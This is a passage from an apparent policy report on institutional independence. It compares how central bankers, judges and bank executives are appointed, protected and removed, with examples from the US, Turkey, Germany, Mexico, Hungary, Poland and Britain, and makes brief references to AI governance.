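Roberts used history to reconcile the two rulings. Congress chartered national banks in 1791 and 1816 and put them largely beyond the president's control, so he treated the Fed as continuing a tradition that the framers had accepted. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting, saw "serious tension" between the two decisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026). Her complaint has some force, because the Fed supervises banks and writes binding rules for them, much as the Federal Trade Commission does for other companies, and its protection now depends heavily on its historical link to those early banks.

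The Congressional Research Service describes the Fed as the only exception, for now, to the rule that presidents can dismiss senior executive officers at will. It suggests that future exceptions may need a precedent from the founding era, which a federal AI commission would have trouble finding. Congress probably could not solve this by giving the job to the Fed, because a footnote in *Cook* withholds approval from any new regulatory powers only loosely connected to monetary policy. The Federal Trade Commission, which announced its investigation of AI companies the morning after their safety accord, is now led by people whom the president can dismiss for any reason.

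Protection from removal can also benefit officials who should be removed. In 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption agency detained Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the country's central bank, on suspicion of bribery and barred him from his duties. The European Union's Court of Justice, which hears such disputes for countries that use the euro, annulled the ban in February 2019 because Latvia had not produced enough evidence. Rimšēvičs could therefore return to work until his term ended that December. A Latvian court convicted him of bribery in 2023, though he denied the charge. The EU court's decision was probably right given the evidence it had. A standard of evidence high enough to stop a president from removing an official on a pretext will sometimes keep a guilty official in office until the evidence is complete.

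### The Fed under Kevin Warsh

Trump tried again in August 2026, when the White House demanded that Cook respond to the allegations, which ABC News' *Trump moving forward with attempt to fire Lisa Cook* (2026) described as unproven. She replied that they gave him no legal grounds to fire her, according to the Black Information Network's *Trump Tries Again To Remove Lisa Cook After Supreme Court Blocked Firing* (2026). This time he began by giving her notice and a chance to respond, so the courts may have to decide whether the allegations amount to cause, a question they avoided in June.

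By then Kevin Warsh, a former governor chosen by Trump, had replaced Jerome Powell as Fed chair. Warsh faced his first interest-rate decision in June, when inflation was high, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Warsh faces first big test as Fed chair with markets watching closely* (2026). Chairs normally leave the board when their term as chair ends, but Powell stayed on as a governor, which his separate term allowed him to do until January 2028. He therefore kept his vote and denied Trump a vacancy to fill.

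Powell had reason to worry about the Fed. In January he had disclosed that the Justice Department was threatening to indict him over his testimony to Congress about building renovations. He called the threat a punishment for not setting interest rates as the president preferred. Williams (2026) warned in *Who really controls the Fed board?* that Powell's presence on the board could bring a power struggle, because few explicit rules govern how the board runs itself. A former chair had stayed on before. Marriner Eccles remained a governor after President Truman declined to keep him as chair in 1948, and three years later he helped the Fed win its independence from the Treasury.

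In late August, a Reuters report carried by InfoMoney, *Após embates com o Fed, Trump vê até 4 chances* (2026), said Trump could have up to four openings to reshape the Fed's leadership, compared with the two vacancies scheduled in a presidential term. The November elections probably closed most of them. Democrats won the Senate, and Irwin expects them to block any nominee they consider too close to the president (*Trump can't pack the Fed board with allies now*, 2026). Earlier chairs relied on deputies they had helped to choose. Warsh may have to work with the board he inherited, as the Wall Street Journal's Nick Timiraos observed in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kevin Warsh Inherits a Fed Board He Cannot Reshape* (2026).

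Timiraos called the earlier obstacles piecemeal. They included court rulings, Powell's decision to stay and a blockade of Fed nominees by one Republican senator, Thom Tillis. Fourteen-year terms gave the judges, Powell and Tillis time to act, but each could have chosen otherwise. If Powell had retired as expected, Trump would have had another seat to fill before the elections.

### Whether independence lowers inflation

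Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti produced the most influential measurements of central bank independence in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992). They scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on sixteen features, each between 0 and 1, including who appoints the governor, the grounds for dismissal, the bank's stated goals and the limits on lending to the government. For example, a governor's term of more than eight years scored 1, and a term of less than four scored 0.

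In industrial countries, banks with more legal independence had lower inflation. In developing countries, legal independence made no visible difference, but inflation was higher in countries with rapid turnover of governors. Argentina, for example, replaced its governor almost once a year on average over the four decades, regardless of the legal term. In this report's terms, the legal scores measured formal control, while turnover came closer to measuring effective control. Turnover is still an imperfect measure, because a governor who always obeys may keep the job for decades, and high inflation may itself cause dismissals.

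*Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Germany and Switzerland had the most independent central banks and average inflation of about 3%. New Zealand and Spain, whose central banks were among the least independent, averaged 7.6% and 8.5%. Growth and unemployment showed no relationship with independence, so lower inflation did not appear to require slower growth or higher unemployment.

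Sixteen countries is a small sample, and their central banks were not made independent at random. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both demand an independent bank and punish any government that lets prices rise. Adam Posen made a version of this argument in 1993 and 1995. He thought the financial industry was the decisive group, because inflation reduces the real value of what lenders are owed. He built an index of how strongly each country's financial sector could oppose inflation, and found that legal independence explained little once he took the index into account. If he is right, a country that copied Germany's central bank law would not get Germany's inflation rate unless it also had a strong lobby for stable prices.

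In *Why Does Inflation Differ across Countries?* (1997), Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron tested central bank independence against several other explanations for inflation in about 60 countries, using data from 1973 onwards. Countries that traded more had lower inflation, and politically unstable ones had higher inflation. After they allowed for these differences, independence had almost no effect. But a crude index of independence could hide a real effect, and political stability may be part of how independence works, since a stable government is more likely to leave its central bank alone.

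Studies of reforms give better evidence of cause and effect because they compare the same country before and after. Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, Pablo Querubín and James Robinson (2008) found that making a central bank more independent lowered inflation most in countries with middling checks on their politicians. It had less effect where checks were strong, because policy was already reasonable, and where they were very weak, because the government ignored the new law. This pattern seems to fit the evidence better than the claim that independence works everywhere or that it does nothing.

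### Pressure without a dismissal

A president can also influence a central bank without removing anyone. Thomas Drechsel, an economist at the University of Maryland, searched presidential archives and found about 800 personal contacts between presidents and Fed officials from 1933 to 2016. Nixon had 160 of them and Clinton had six.

A president may meet Fed officials for reasons other than pressure, such as to hear about a banking crisis. Drechsel therefore relied on an episode with a well-documented motive. In late 1971 Nixon, who wanted a strong economy for the 1972 election, met Burns often and urged him to loosen policy, and White House tapes recorded some of what he said. Drechsel used that episode to identify similar pressure in the rest of the data. He estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by roughly 7 or 8% over the following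 decade without a lasting gain in output.

The size of that estimate is uncertain because it depends on one president and one chair, and oil prices also rose sharply in the 1970s. The direction of the effect is more convincing. Burns gave way even though his term as governor had years left to run and he was fully protected from dismissal. He could have refused Nixon without losing his seat, but he would have lost an old friendship and perhaps his second term as chair.

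Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, soon moved from persuading central bank governors to dismissing them. He believes that high interest rates cause inflation, the opposite of what nearly all economists think. In 2018 he gained the power to appoint the bank's governor by decree, and cut the term from five years to four. He dismissed Murat Çetinkaya in July 2019 for not lowering rates, and Murat Uysal in November 2020. The next governor, Naci Ağbal, had served four months when Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after Ağbal raised the main rate to 19%.

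Şahap Kavcıoğlu, who replaced him, cut the rate to 14% by the end of the year. The lira lost over 40% of its value against the dollar in 2021, and official inflation rose from about 16% when Ağbal left to 85% in October 2022. Energy prices rose everywhere after Russia invaded Ukraine, but inflation in the euro area peaked below 11%, so most of the rise in Turkey probably had domestic causes. After the 2023 election Erdoğan appointed Hafize Gaye Erkan, who raised the main rate to 45%. Her successor, Fatih Karahan, raised it to 50% in March 2024.

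Each dismissal also taught the next governor what would happen if he disagreed. By 2021 Erdoğan no longer needed to give detailed instructions.

### Answering for the results

Central bankers usually decide independently how to pursue a goal that someone else sets. In the United States, Congress has set the goal of maximum employment, stable prices and moderate long-term interest rates, but the Fed itself has defined stable prices as 2% inflation since 2012. In Britain, the government sets the target, also 2%, and the Bank of England's governor must write a public letter to the finance minister whenever inflation misses it by more than one percentage point. Anyone with access to the official statistics can check whether inflation has missed the target.

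The Fed's chair also testifies to Congress twice a year and holds a press conference after each interest-rate meeting. The Fed publishes minutes after three weeks and full transcripts after about five years. It therefore explains its decisions at length, but its officials are rarely penalized as a result. US inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022, after the Fed had kept rates near zero until that March. Most economists now think the Fed, which was free to set rates without politicians' approval, acted too late. The Senate had confirmed Powell for a second term as chair in May, by 80 votes to 19, when inflation was already above 8%. Senators may reasonably have blamed the pandemic and the war in Ukraine, or thought that a new chair would do no better.

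New Zealand tried something much closer to Walsh's contract. Under a 1989 law, the finance minister and the central bank's governor signed a public agreement on an inflation target, and the minister could dismiss the governor for missing the target. Officials also considered tying the governor's pay to inflation but dropped the idea, partly because a governor who earned a bonus while unemployment rose would have looked terrible. The government could still override the target, but only by a published order that expired after a year. In 1992, Susanne Lohmann proposed a similar arrangement, in which governments could overrule a central banker in an emergency but would face consequences serious enough to stop them doing it routinely.

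The first agreement, in March 1990, required inflation of between 0 and 2% by the end of 1992. Inflation had averaged more than 10% over the previous two decades. Don Brash, the governor, met the target early, but unemployment also rose above 10%. It is hard to say how much the agreement contributed to either result, because other rich countries were reducing inflation in the same years without one.

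In 1995 and 1996 inflation went above the limit. The minister could have dismissed Brash but did not, and after the 1996 election the government widened the range to 0 to 3%. McCallum might have predicted this. A more charitable reading is that automatic dismissal would have been foolish when the overshoot was small and Brash could explain it. Either way, the contract had not removed discretion, because the minister still had to judge whether the failure was excusable.

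### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Paul Tucker was deputy governor of the Bank of England until 2013. In *Unelected Power* (2018) he asked when a democracy may properly hand decisions to officials whom voters cannot remove. His answer is stricter than one might expect from a central banker. He would insulate an agency from day-to-day politics only if all of these hold:

1. The legislature can state the goal clearly enough to monitor it.
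2. The public's preferences about the goal are reasonably stable.
3. Elected politicians would have trouble keeping to a promise about it, as in the inflation-bias model.
4. The agency's tools work, and outside experts can judge how it uses them.
5. The agency will not make major choices about society's values, or about who gains and who loses.
6. Success brings enough public esteem to motivate the people in charge.

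Even then, he wants a legislature to delegate power openly after public debate. A committee should make the decisions, its members should serve long, staggered terms, and the agency should publish its operating principles. The law should also state in advance what happens in an emergency outside the mandate, so that officials neither fail to act nor quietly give themselves new powers.

The esteem condition addresses a weakness in Walsh's contract. Even if nobody will reliably fine a central banker for inflation, she may want to be remembered like Paul Volcker, who brought US inflation down in the early 1980s, rather than like Burns, who is known for failing to control it.

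Setting a short-term interest rate meets Tucker's conditions fairly well, but some of what central banks have done since 2008 does not. Buying trillions of dollars of bonds raises the price of assets that richer people mostly own, and rescuing one company while another fails creates winners and losers directly. Under his fifth condition, elected politicians would take back many of those choices, or at least agree the limits beforehand. Defenders of the central banks reply that ordinary interest rates also help borrowers at savers' expense, so there is no clear line between the two kinds of policy. Tucker accepts that the difference is one of degree.

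Several decisions about frontier AI systems would fail the same condition because they are choices about values, such as whether a model may help a government select military targets, or how much risk the public should bear in return for faster medical research. A central banker's protections would suit a narrower job, such as judging whether a model has passed a set of safety tests, if someone can write a target for it as clear as 2% inflation. Tucker's requirement that a legislature delegate the power is even harder to meet, because the executives who now make these decisions got their authority by founding or joining a company.

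## Judges: methods of appointment and security of tenure

Anyone can compare a central banker's record with an inflation target, but no published number measures how well a judge decides cases. The losing side is often the government or somebody rich. If losers could have judges dismissed for wrong decisions, judges would start to consider which litigants were powerful enough to do it. Most democracies therefore make judges harder to remove than almost any other office-holder, including Federal Reserve governors, whom a president can dismiss for cause.

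### What the protection costs

The king could once dismiss English judges at will. Under the Act of Settlement of 1701, they kept their posts for as long as they behaved well, and could be removed only at the request of both houses of Parliament. Parliament has used this power once, in 1830, against an Irish judge who had taken money paid into his court.

The drafters of the US Constitution adopted the same standard for federal judges and also forbade Congress to cut their pay. Alexander Hamilton defended life tenure in 1788 partly by arguing that courts are weak, since they command no soldiers, control no budget and rely on others to carry out their judgments. His argument supports protecting someone whose main power is to refuse the government, but it is much less persuasive for the head of a powerful organisation.

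The usual remedy for a wrong decision is an appeal, which corrects the decision but leaves the judge in place. In 1804 the House of Representatives impeached Samuel Chase, a Supreme Court justice, largely for the partisan way he ran trials. The Senate acquitted him, and Congress has since been very reluctant to remove judges for their rulings. The House has impeached 15 federal judges in more than two centuries and the Senate has convicted eight, mostly for corruption, tax evasion or perjury. A judge who is honest but careless is therefore unlikely to be removed. Nobody can appeal the highest court's decisions, so the public has to accept its mistakes or change the law.

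### Who screens and who decides

| | Who screens | Who decides | Qualifications | Term | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal courts | White House, FBI, Senate committee | President, with a Senate majority | None in law | Life | Impeachment by the House, then two-thirds of the Senate |
| High Court of England and Wales | Independent commission | A minister, who receives one name | Seven years as a qualified lawyer, good character | Until age 75 | Request from both houses of Parliament |
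| Germany's Constitutional Court | Party negotiators, parliamentary committee | Two-thirds of one chamber of parliament | Full legal qualification, aged 40 or over | Single 12-year term, ending by 68 | Federal president, if two-thirds of the court's judges agree |
| US states with contested elections | Parties, or nobody | Voters | Usually a law licence | A few years, renewable | Election defeat, impeachment or a disciplinary body |
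| Missouri's top court | Commission of lawyers, laypeople and the chief justice | Governor, from three names, then voters | Law licence, aged 30 or over | 12 years, renewable | Defeat in a yes-or-no vote, impeachment or a disciplinary body |
| Mexican federal trial judges since 2025 | Committees from the three branches of government | Voters | Law degree with good marks | Nine years, renewable | Election defeat or an elected disciplinary tribunal |

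Life tenure makes the timing of US Supreme Court appointments depend on luck and tactics. Jimmy Carter appointed no justices in four years, while Donald Trump appointed three in his first term. Justices can time their retirement so that a president they like picks their successor. When Antonin Scalia died in February 2016, the Senate's Republican majority refused to consider President Obama's nominee, Merrick Garland, and the seat stayed empty until Trump filled it. Each appointment also matters more than it used to, because justices serve longer. Steven Calabresi and James Lindgren (2006) calculated that justices who left the court before 1970 had served about 15 years on average, while those who left between 1970 and 2005 had served about 26.

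In England and Wales, the Lord Chancellor, a cabinet minister who also headed the judiciary, used to choose judges after private conversations with senior ones. The Constitutional Reform Act 2005 created a Judicial Appointments Commission to select candidates. Its 15 members are seven judicial office-holders, two lawyers and six laypeople, one of whom chairs it. The commission advertises posts, tests and interviews applicants, and recommends one person for each vacancy. For a High Court post, the Lord Chancellor can reject a name once and ask the commission to reconsider once, with written reasons each time, so he can't keep refusing candidates until the commission recommends a friend. For most lower posts, the Lord Chief Justice decides. The commission's main weakness is that voters have almost no way to correct it if its idea of merit favours people who resemble the existing judges.

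Germany's method gives the opposition a veto. Each chamber of parliament elects half of the Constitutional Court's 16 judges by a two-thirds majority. No party normally controls that many seats, so the parties take turns naming candidates whom the others can tolerate. This arrangement broke down in July 2025, when conservative members of parliament refused to support the Social Democrats' nominee, the law professor Frauke Brosius-Gersdorf, partly because of her views on abortion. Parliament called off the vote and filled the seats in September, after she had withdrawn. A judge whose term has ended stays until a successor arrives, so blocking a candidate does not leave the court short of members.

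American states turned to elections in the 19th century to free judges from the party bosses who had been appointing them, according to a historian of judicial elections writing in The Daily Beast (*Judicial Elections Are a Mess*). About 90% of state judges now face an election of some kind. Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, counted 39 states where trial judges had to face voters again to keep their seats. Eight of these states held partisan elections, 21 held nonpartisan elections, and ten had voters decide only whether to keep the judge, with no opponent on the ballot.

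The yes-or-no vote is part of a compromise that Missouri adopted in 1940. Under the Missouri Plan, a commission draws up a short list and the governor must pick from it. The new judge faces voters after at least a year in office, and again at the end of each term. *The Judges We Choose*, a comparison by the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity, notes that states fill these commissions in different ways, usually with a mixture of lawyers, judges and citizens whom the governor appoints. Voters rarely dismiss a judge, but in 2010 Iowans removed three supreme court justices who had joined a unanimous ruling in favour of same-sex marriage.

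### Mexico's election of 2025

Mexico has gone further than any US state in electing judges. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador was angry at rulings against his projects, and in September 2024 his party, Morena, and its allies amended the constitution so that voters would choose all judges.

An amendment needs two-thirds of Congress, and the allies had won a majority of votes but fewer than two-thirds. No party's share of seats may exceed its share of the vote by more than eight percentage points. According to ConstitutionNet's *Bargaining Among Partners*, the three allied parties gained extra seats by running joint candidates and registering the winners so that no party broke its own limit, although the alliance as a whole exceeded its share of the vote by more than twice that margin. Defectors supplied the remaining votes it needed in the Senate. In October the alliance also barred courts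 from reviewing constitutional amendments.

Mexico's first judicial vote, on 1 June 2025, covered the whole Supreme Court and about half of the other federal judges. The electoral institute estimated turnout at 12.57% to 13.32%, using a sample of 1,664 polling stations (Duran, *Mexico Holds First Judicial Elections, Sees Low Voter Turnout*, 2025). A year earlier, 61% had voted in the general election. Mexico News Daily's *Fewer than 1 in 7 Mexicans voted in first-ever judicial elections* (2025) cites a small exit poll in which 54% backed candidates who seemed sympathetic to Morena. If that poll was accurate, about 7% of registered voters were enough to shape the country's courts.

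Voters had little chance of knowing the 3,202 candidates for 850 posts as federal judges and magistrates. The think tank México Evalúa calculated that the ballot design and the way officials distributed vacancies gave 133 of them a better chance of winning (Friedrich Naumann Foundation). Campaigners handed out folded guides showing which names to pick, and all nine winners of Supreme Court seats appeared on them. International observers said the result raised "reasonable doubts" about the court's independence from the executive (Mexico News Daily, 2025).

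President Claudia Sheinbaum called the election a great success but accepted that the process could improve. *Low Turnout Mars Mexico's Bid to Elect Its Judges* points out that mistakes are hard to correct because much of the design is in the constitution. The governing alliance still amended the constitution in 2026, moving the second round of voting from 2027 to 2028 (Villarreal, 2026, *Reforma judicial obliga a estados a cambiar sus leyes*) and changing the rules for candidates (Ruiz Rubio, 2026, *Elecciones del Poder Judicial 2028*).

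### Sentences before an election

Pennsylvania's elected judges serve for ten years and then face a yes-or-no vote that they nearly always win, so elections seem unlikely to affect them much. Huber and Gordon examined 22,095 sentences these judges gave for aggravated assault, rape and robbery between 1990 and 1999. They compared sentences early and late in judges' terms, controlling for the crime, the defendant's record and, in one version, any fixed differences among the 425 judges.

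Judges about to face voters gave sentences at least three months longer than judges who had just won a term. The difference was 24 to 37% of the median sentence of about a year. Across all these cases, Huber and Gordon attributed between 1,818 and 2,705 extra years of prison to approaching elections.

Their explanation is that voters hear about judges mainly when something goes wrong. A man who leaves prison early and robs a shop makes the news, but one who serves two years too many usually doesn't. A judge is therefore safer being harsh, even when constituents are fairly lenient. Cohen, Klement and Neeman (2015), in *Judicial Decision Making*, also used Pennsylvania data but found that judges with a reputation for harshness become milder before an election, while those with a reputation for leniency become stricter. Both findings imply that the date of the election affects the sentence.

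Berdejó and Yuchtman (2012), in *Crime, Punishment, and Politics*, studied sentencing in Washington State, where judges can face election opponents every four years. They focused on 18,447 convictions for murder, rape, robbery and assault, drawn from 276,119 cases that 265 judges heard between 1995 and 2006. Sentences were about 10% longer at the end of a judge's electoral cycle than at the beginning, or roughly half a year on an average sentence of 67 months. Judges also exceeded the recommended range 50% more often at the end of the cycle.

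Something other than elections, such as prosecutors' behaviour, might also change on a four-year cycle and explain the pattern, so Berdejó and Yuchtman looked for the pattern where elections could not have caused it. Sentences for minor crimes showed no such cycle, and sentences in neighbouring Oregon, where judges run on a different schedule, did not follow Washington's. Judges who were about to retire also did not become harsher at the end of their last term. These checks make the electoral explanation convincing for Washington.

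Dippel and Poyker studied ten states in *How Common Are Electoral Cycles in Criminal Sentencing* and found a cycle only in Pennsylvania, Washington and North Carolina, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Elections Make Judges Less 'Tough-on-Crime' Than Previously Thought*. They think the difference depends on whether judges face serious competition. Gordon and Huber's findings in Kansas support this explanation, since they found a cycle in counties with partisan contests but none in counties with yes-or-no votes. Pennsylvania doesn't fit it, because the state has a cycle even though its sitting judges have no opponents.

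A supporter of elections could defend the harsher sentences as democratic, since about 83% of people in US surveys between 1972 and 2006 said their local courts were not harsh enough. But Huber and Gordon cite an experiment in which nearly everyone who read a newspaper account of a case wanted a longer sentence, while far fewer people did after reading a detailed account of the court proceedings. Judges who please voters may therefore be responding to opinions based on incomplete accounts. Even people who want longer sentences would struggle to justify giving one robber three months more than another because his judge's term was ending.

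### Whether the method produces better judges

Elections might still select good judges, whatever effect they have on those judges once in office. *Reducing Partisanship in Judicial Elections Can Improve Judge Quality* (Ash and MacLeod, 2016) tested this with data on 1,558 state supreme court judges from 1947 to 1994. Several states changed their selection method in those years, so judges chosen under the old and new rules sat on the same court, with the same pay and similar cases. Ash and MacLeod ranked them by how often later courts cited their opinions with approval.

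Judges screened by a Missouri-style commission ranked 8 to 10 percentage points higher than colleagues who had won partisan elections, or about one place higher on a court of nine. Judges chosen in nonpartisan elections had a similar advantage over the partisan group, but it was statistically significant in only two of seven alternative measures. Replacing nonpartisan elections with commissions made no detectable difference, possibly because governors can still choose from the commission's list on political grounds.

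A gain of one place in nine is modest, and citations measure a judge's influence on the law better than they measure fairness to the people in court, though the citation rankings were consistent with bar associations' ratings of judges. In an earlier version of the study, *Selection and Incentive Effects of Elections*, Ash and MacLeod also found that sitting judges did better work after their states replaced contested nonpartisan elections with yes-or-no votes. Nonpartisan elections thus seem to select better judges than partisan ones, but judges already in office seem to do better work when they don't face opponents.

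### The argument for a single term

Appointed judges, like elected ones, can be influenced by the wish to keep their jobs. Ash and MacLeod cite research by Joanna Shepherd showing that state judges tend to lean towards whoever decides whether to reappoint them, whether that is the voters or the governor.

If another term is worth $500,000 to a judge, and a ruling against the government would cut her chance of getting it by 20 percentage points, the ruling costs her $100,000 on average. A judge with a non-renewable term loses nothing by the same ruling, because no one can offer her a second term. Washington's retiring judges were in nearly this position, and their sentences no longer followed the election cycle.

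In 1970, Germany gave all its Constitutional Court judges single 12-year terms. Until then, some had served eight-year terms and could seek another. Under the single term, parliament cannot use reappointment to reward or punish judges, and the court still gets new members regularly, which life tenure does not ensure. Reformers in the United States have proposed single 18-year terms for the nine Supreme Court justices, with one seat opening every two years. A president who served eight years would normally fill four of the nine seats, one short of a majority.

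A judge limited to a single term may still hope for another job afterwards. A ruling that cut her chance of a $2 million job by 10 percentage points would cost her an expected $200,000. Christine Hohmann-Dennhardt left Germany's Constitutional Court in early 2011 and joined the management board of the carmaker Daimler within weeks. Roman Herzog went from president of the court to president of Germany in 1994. These moves show how attractive the jobs open to former judges can be, though neither shows that a judge slanted a ruling. In 2017 the court's judges adopted guidelines that ask former members to wait a year before working on subjects they had handled.

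A judge elected to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court at 56 reaches the court's age limit as her 12-year term ends and can live on her pension. One elected at 45 leaves at 57 and may be tempted to start another career. Choosing older judges reduces this temptation but excludes some good younger candidates.

A single term does not change what a judge believes or how grateful she feels to the party that chose her. Stephan Harbarth was a senior member of parliament for the governing Christian Democrats when he was elected to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court in 2018, and he became its president in 2020. The two-thirds rule is supposed to deal with that problem by requiring support from other parties. A single term also removes an incentive to work carefully, because judges cannot be reappointed.

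### Recusal, disclosure and discipline

A judge who keeps her post for decades will sometimes get a case that involves a friend, an investment or a former client. Recusal, or stepping aside from that case, depends on disclosure, because litigants can't object to an interest they don't know about.

Elections make such conflicts more common. The head of Massey Energy, a coal company facing a $50 million verdict in West Virginia, spent about $3 million to help elect Brent Benjamin to the state's supreme court. Benjamin refused to step aside and voted with a 3–2 majority to overturn the verdict. In 2009 the US Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that he should not have heard the case.

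Supreme Court justices decide for themselves whether to step aside from a case. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Justice Clarence Thomas had for years accepted luxury travel from Harlan Crow, a rich Republican donor, without disclosing it. Thomas said colleagues had advised him that he did not need to report hospitality from close friends. That November the court published its first code of conduct, which all nine justices signed. Under the code, justices should avoid outside influence and step aside when a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality. But the code created no body to receive complaints, investigate them or impose a penalty.

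Having an enforcer carries risks. Nobody can stand in for a missing justice, so each recusal leaves eight justices and risks a tie. Litigants might also file complaints to disqualify justices they expect to vote against them. Justice Elena Kagan suggested in 2024 that a panel of experienced lower-court judges could handle complaints. Germany's Constitutional Court has one working solution to these problems. The other judges decide whether a colleague must step aside, and they draw a replacement by lot from the court's other half.

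Lower federal judges in the United States can reprimand a colleague or stop assigning them cases, but cannot dismiss them. Pauline Newman, an appeals judge then aged 96, refused medical tests after colleagues questioned her fitness. In September 2023 they stopped assigning her cases for a year, and they have since renewed the order. Newman insists that she is fit, and she keeps her title and salary. Her colleagues have come close to removing her without an impeachment, and whether that seems reasonable depends on whether they are right about her health.

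In England and Wales, a separate office investigates complaints about judges' conduct. Any penalty must be agreed by the Lord Chancellor, who is a government minister, and the Lord Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary. The office does not consider complaints that a judge decided a case wrongly, which are a matter for appeal.

### Hungary's retirement age

Protection from dismissal does not stop a government from changing a court's size, its judges' retirement age or the body that picks them. In 2010, Hungary's Fidesz party won about 53% of the vote and two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which let it rewrite the constitution and elect constitutional judges without another party's help. It enlarged the Constitutional Court from 11 members to 15 and filled the new seats. A two-thirds rule like Germany's forces parties to compromise only while no party holds two-thirds of the seats.

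In January 2012 Hungary's government also lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. About 270 judges, roughly a tenth of the total, had to leave within a year, and many of them held senior posts. The government said it was bringing judges into line with other workers, although the general pension age was rising to 65. In November 2012 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the abrupt change was unlawful age discrimination. By then most of the judges had gone and the government had given many of their posts to others. Hungary offered them compensation or a return to work, but generally did not give them back the leadership posts they had lost.

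András Baka, president of Hungary's Supreme Court, criticised the changes and then lost his post when parliament replaced the court with a renamed one and required its president to have at least five years' experience as a judge in Hungary. His 17 years as a judge at the European Court of Human Rights did not count. That court ruled in his favour in 2016, but he never got the job back.

### Poland's judicial council and the attempt to repair it

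The National Council of the Judiciary nominates Poland's judges, and the president appoints them. The constitution reserves 15 of the council's 25 seats for judges but does not specify who chooses them. Other judges did so until December 2017, when the governing Law and Justice party gave the choice to the lower house of parliament, which it controlled. The new council could then nominate judges for vacancies across the country, including in a new Supreme Court chamber that disciplined other judges.

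In 2018 Poland's government lowered the Supreme Court's retirement age from 70 to 65, which affected 27 of its 72 judges. The president could let individual judges stay longer, and the law set no criteria for his decision, so judges nearing 65 had a reason to please him. This time the EU's court acted in time. That October it ordered Poland to suspend the change, and the judges went back to work. In its final ruling in June 2019, the court treated security of tenure as part of the judicial independence that EU law requires, a stronger basis than the age discrimination it had found in Hungary.

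The EU court had more difficulty with the council. In 2019 it told Polish courts to decide whether the disciplinary chamber was independent, taking into account how the council had been chosen. In July 2021 it ruled that the disciplinary system broke EU law. Poland did not fully comply, and from that October the court charged it €1 million a day, later halved, for a total of more than €300 million. The government abolished the chamber in 2022 but kept the council.

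Donald Tusk's coalition took office in December 2023 promising to undo these changes. By then more than 2,500 judges had been appointed or promoted through the disputed council. Removing them all would repeat the offence of dismissing judges through legislation and might cast doubt on their past judgments, but leaving them in place would reward the people who had taken over the council. The coalition also needed new laws, which two successive presidents from the opposing camp, Andrzej Duda and Karol Nawrocki, could veto.

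On 15 May 2026 parliament elected 15 new judges to the council. The coalition's parties had put forward 13 of them (Rzeczpospolita, *143 uchwały w 100 dni*, 2026). A European network of such councils had excluded the earlier council for being too close to politicians, and the new chair, Dariusz Zawistowski, wants to rejoin (Rzeczpospolita, *Nowy szef KRS*, 2026). But politicians also chose the new members, and the president's representative on the council told Rzeczpospolita that it was still an open question whether some of them had been validly elected.

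The dispute has spread to other courts. In June the new council said Constitutional Tribunal panels were irregular without the judges parliament had recently elected, and the Tribunal called this statement unlawful (Rzeczpospolita, *Krajowa Rada Sądownictwa o nowych sędziach TK. Trybunał*, 2026). In July Nawrocki appointed four Supreme Court judges despite the justice minister's warning that this would deepen the legal crisis (Siekaczyński, *Nawrocki nie wycofał się po krytyce Żurka. Powołał nowych sędziów SN*, 2026).

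The coalition has not kept to its own standards either. In 2024 it passed a law barring anyone who had been a politician in the previous four years from the Constitutional Tribunal, but Duda and the Tribunal blocked it. In September 2026 the coalition elected Maciej Berek to the Tribunal, a month after he left Tusk's cabinet. Notes From Poland's *Prime minister's "right-hand man" elected as Polish constitutional court judge* (2026) reports that some coalition members rebelled, and that President Nawrocki had already refused to swear in four other judges that year. In October a new judge took the oath in defiance of the president (Notes From Poland, *New Polish constitutional court judge takes oath in defiance of president*, 2026).

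On 1 December President Nawrocki vetoed the government's bill to settle the status of the improperly appointed judges, according to Notes From Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026). Almost nine years after parliament took over the council, people in Polish courts still can't be sure that the judge hearing their case holds office lawfully.

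## Banks: approval and banning of senior managers

Unlike central bankers and judges, bank executives are private employees, but in most rich countries a regulator can veto their appointment or ban them later. Governments accept this intrusion because a failing bank can lose its depositors' savings, and often taxpayers' money too. Britain's version, the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, has covered banks since 2016, and some people now want to copy it for AI companies.

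### HBOS and the Co-operative Bank

HBOS, one of Britain's largest banks, nearly ran out of money in the autumn of 2008. Lloyds took it over, and the combined bank needed about £20 billion from taxpayers. The regulator fined only one HBOS executive, Peter Cummings, who had run corporate lending. In 2012 it fined him £500,000 and banned him from senior jobs in finance. His division lost the most, but two others also lost billions, and the chair and chief executives responsible for all three were not fined. Andrew Green, a barrister who reviewed the case, concluded in 2015 that the scope of the regulator's investigation had been unreasonably narrow. A later investigation of other former managers ended in 2022 without penalties.

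Parliament set up a Commission on Banking Standards in 2012, after traders at several banks had manipulated a key interest rate. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) reports that every witness agreed that the culture of banks needed to change. The commission concluded in 2013 that senior bankers had avoided blame by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. It wanted regulators to assign duties to named people because it believed that no one would be held responsible otherwise.

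The old system was no better at keeping unsuitable people out. In 2010 the regulator approved Paul Flowers, a Methodist minister and former Labour councillor, as chair of the Co-operative Bank. He had worked in banking for about four years, as a young man. Officials interviewed him for roughly 90 minutes and were reassured that his deputies would be experienced bankers. In 2013 the bank disclosed that it was £1.5 billion short of capital. That November Flowers told a parliamentary committee that the bank had assets of about £3 billion, when the figure was £47 billion.

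A newspaper then published a film of him buying drugs. The regulator banned him in 2018, almost five years after he left the bank, mainly for misusing his work phone and email and for his drug offences. His lack of banking knowledge had mattered much more to the bank's customers, and it was obvious from his CV before he was approved.

### An appointment from start to finish

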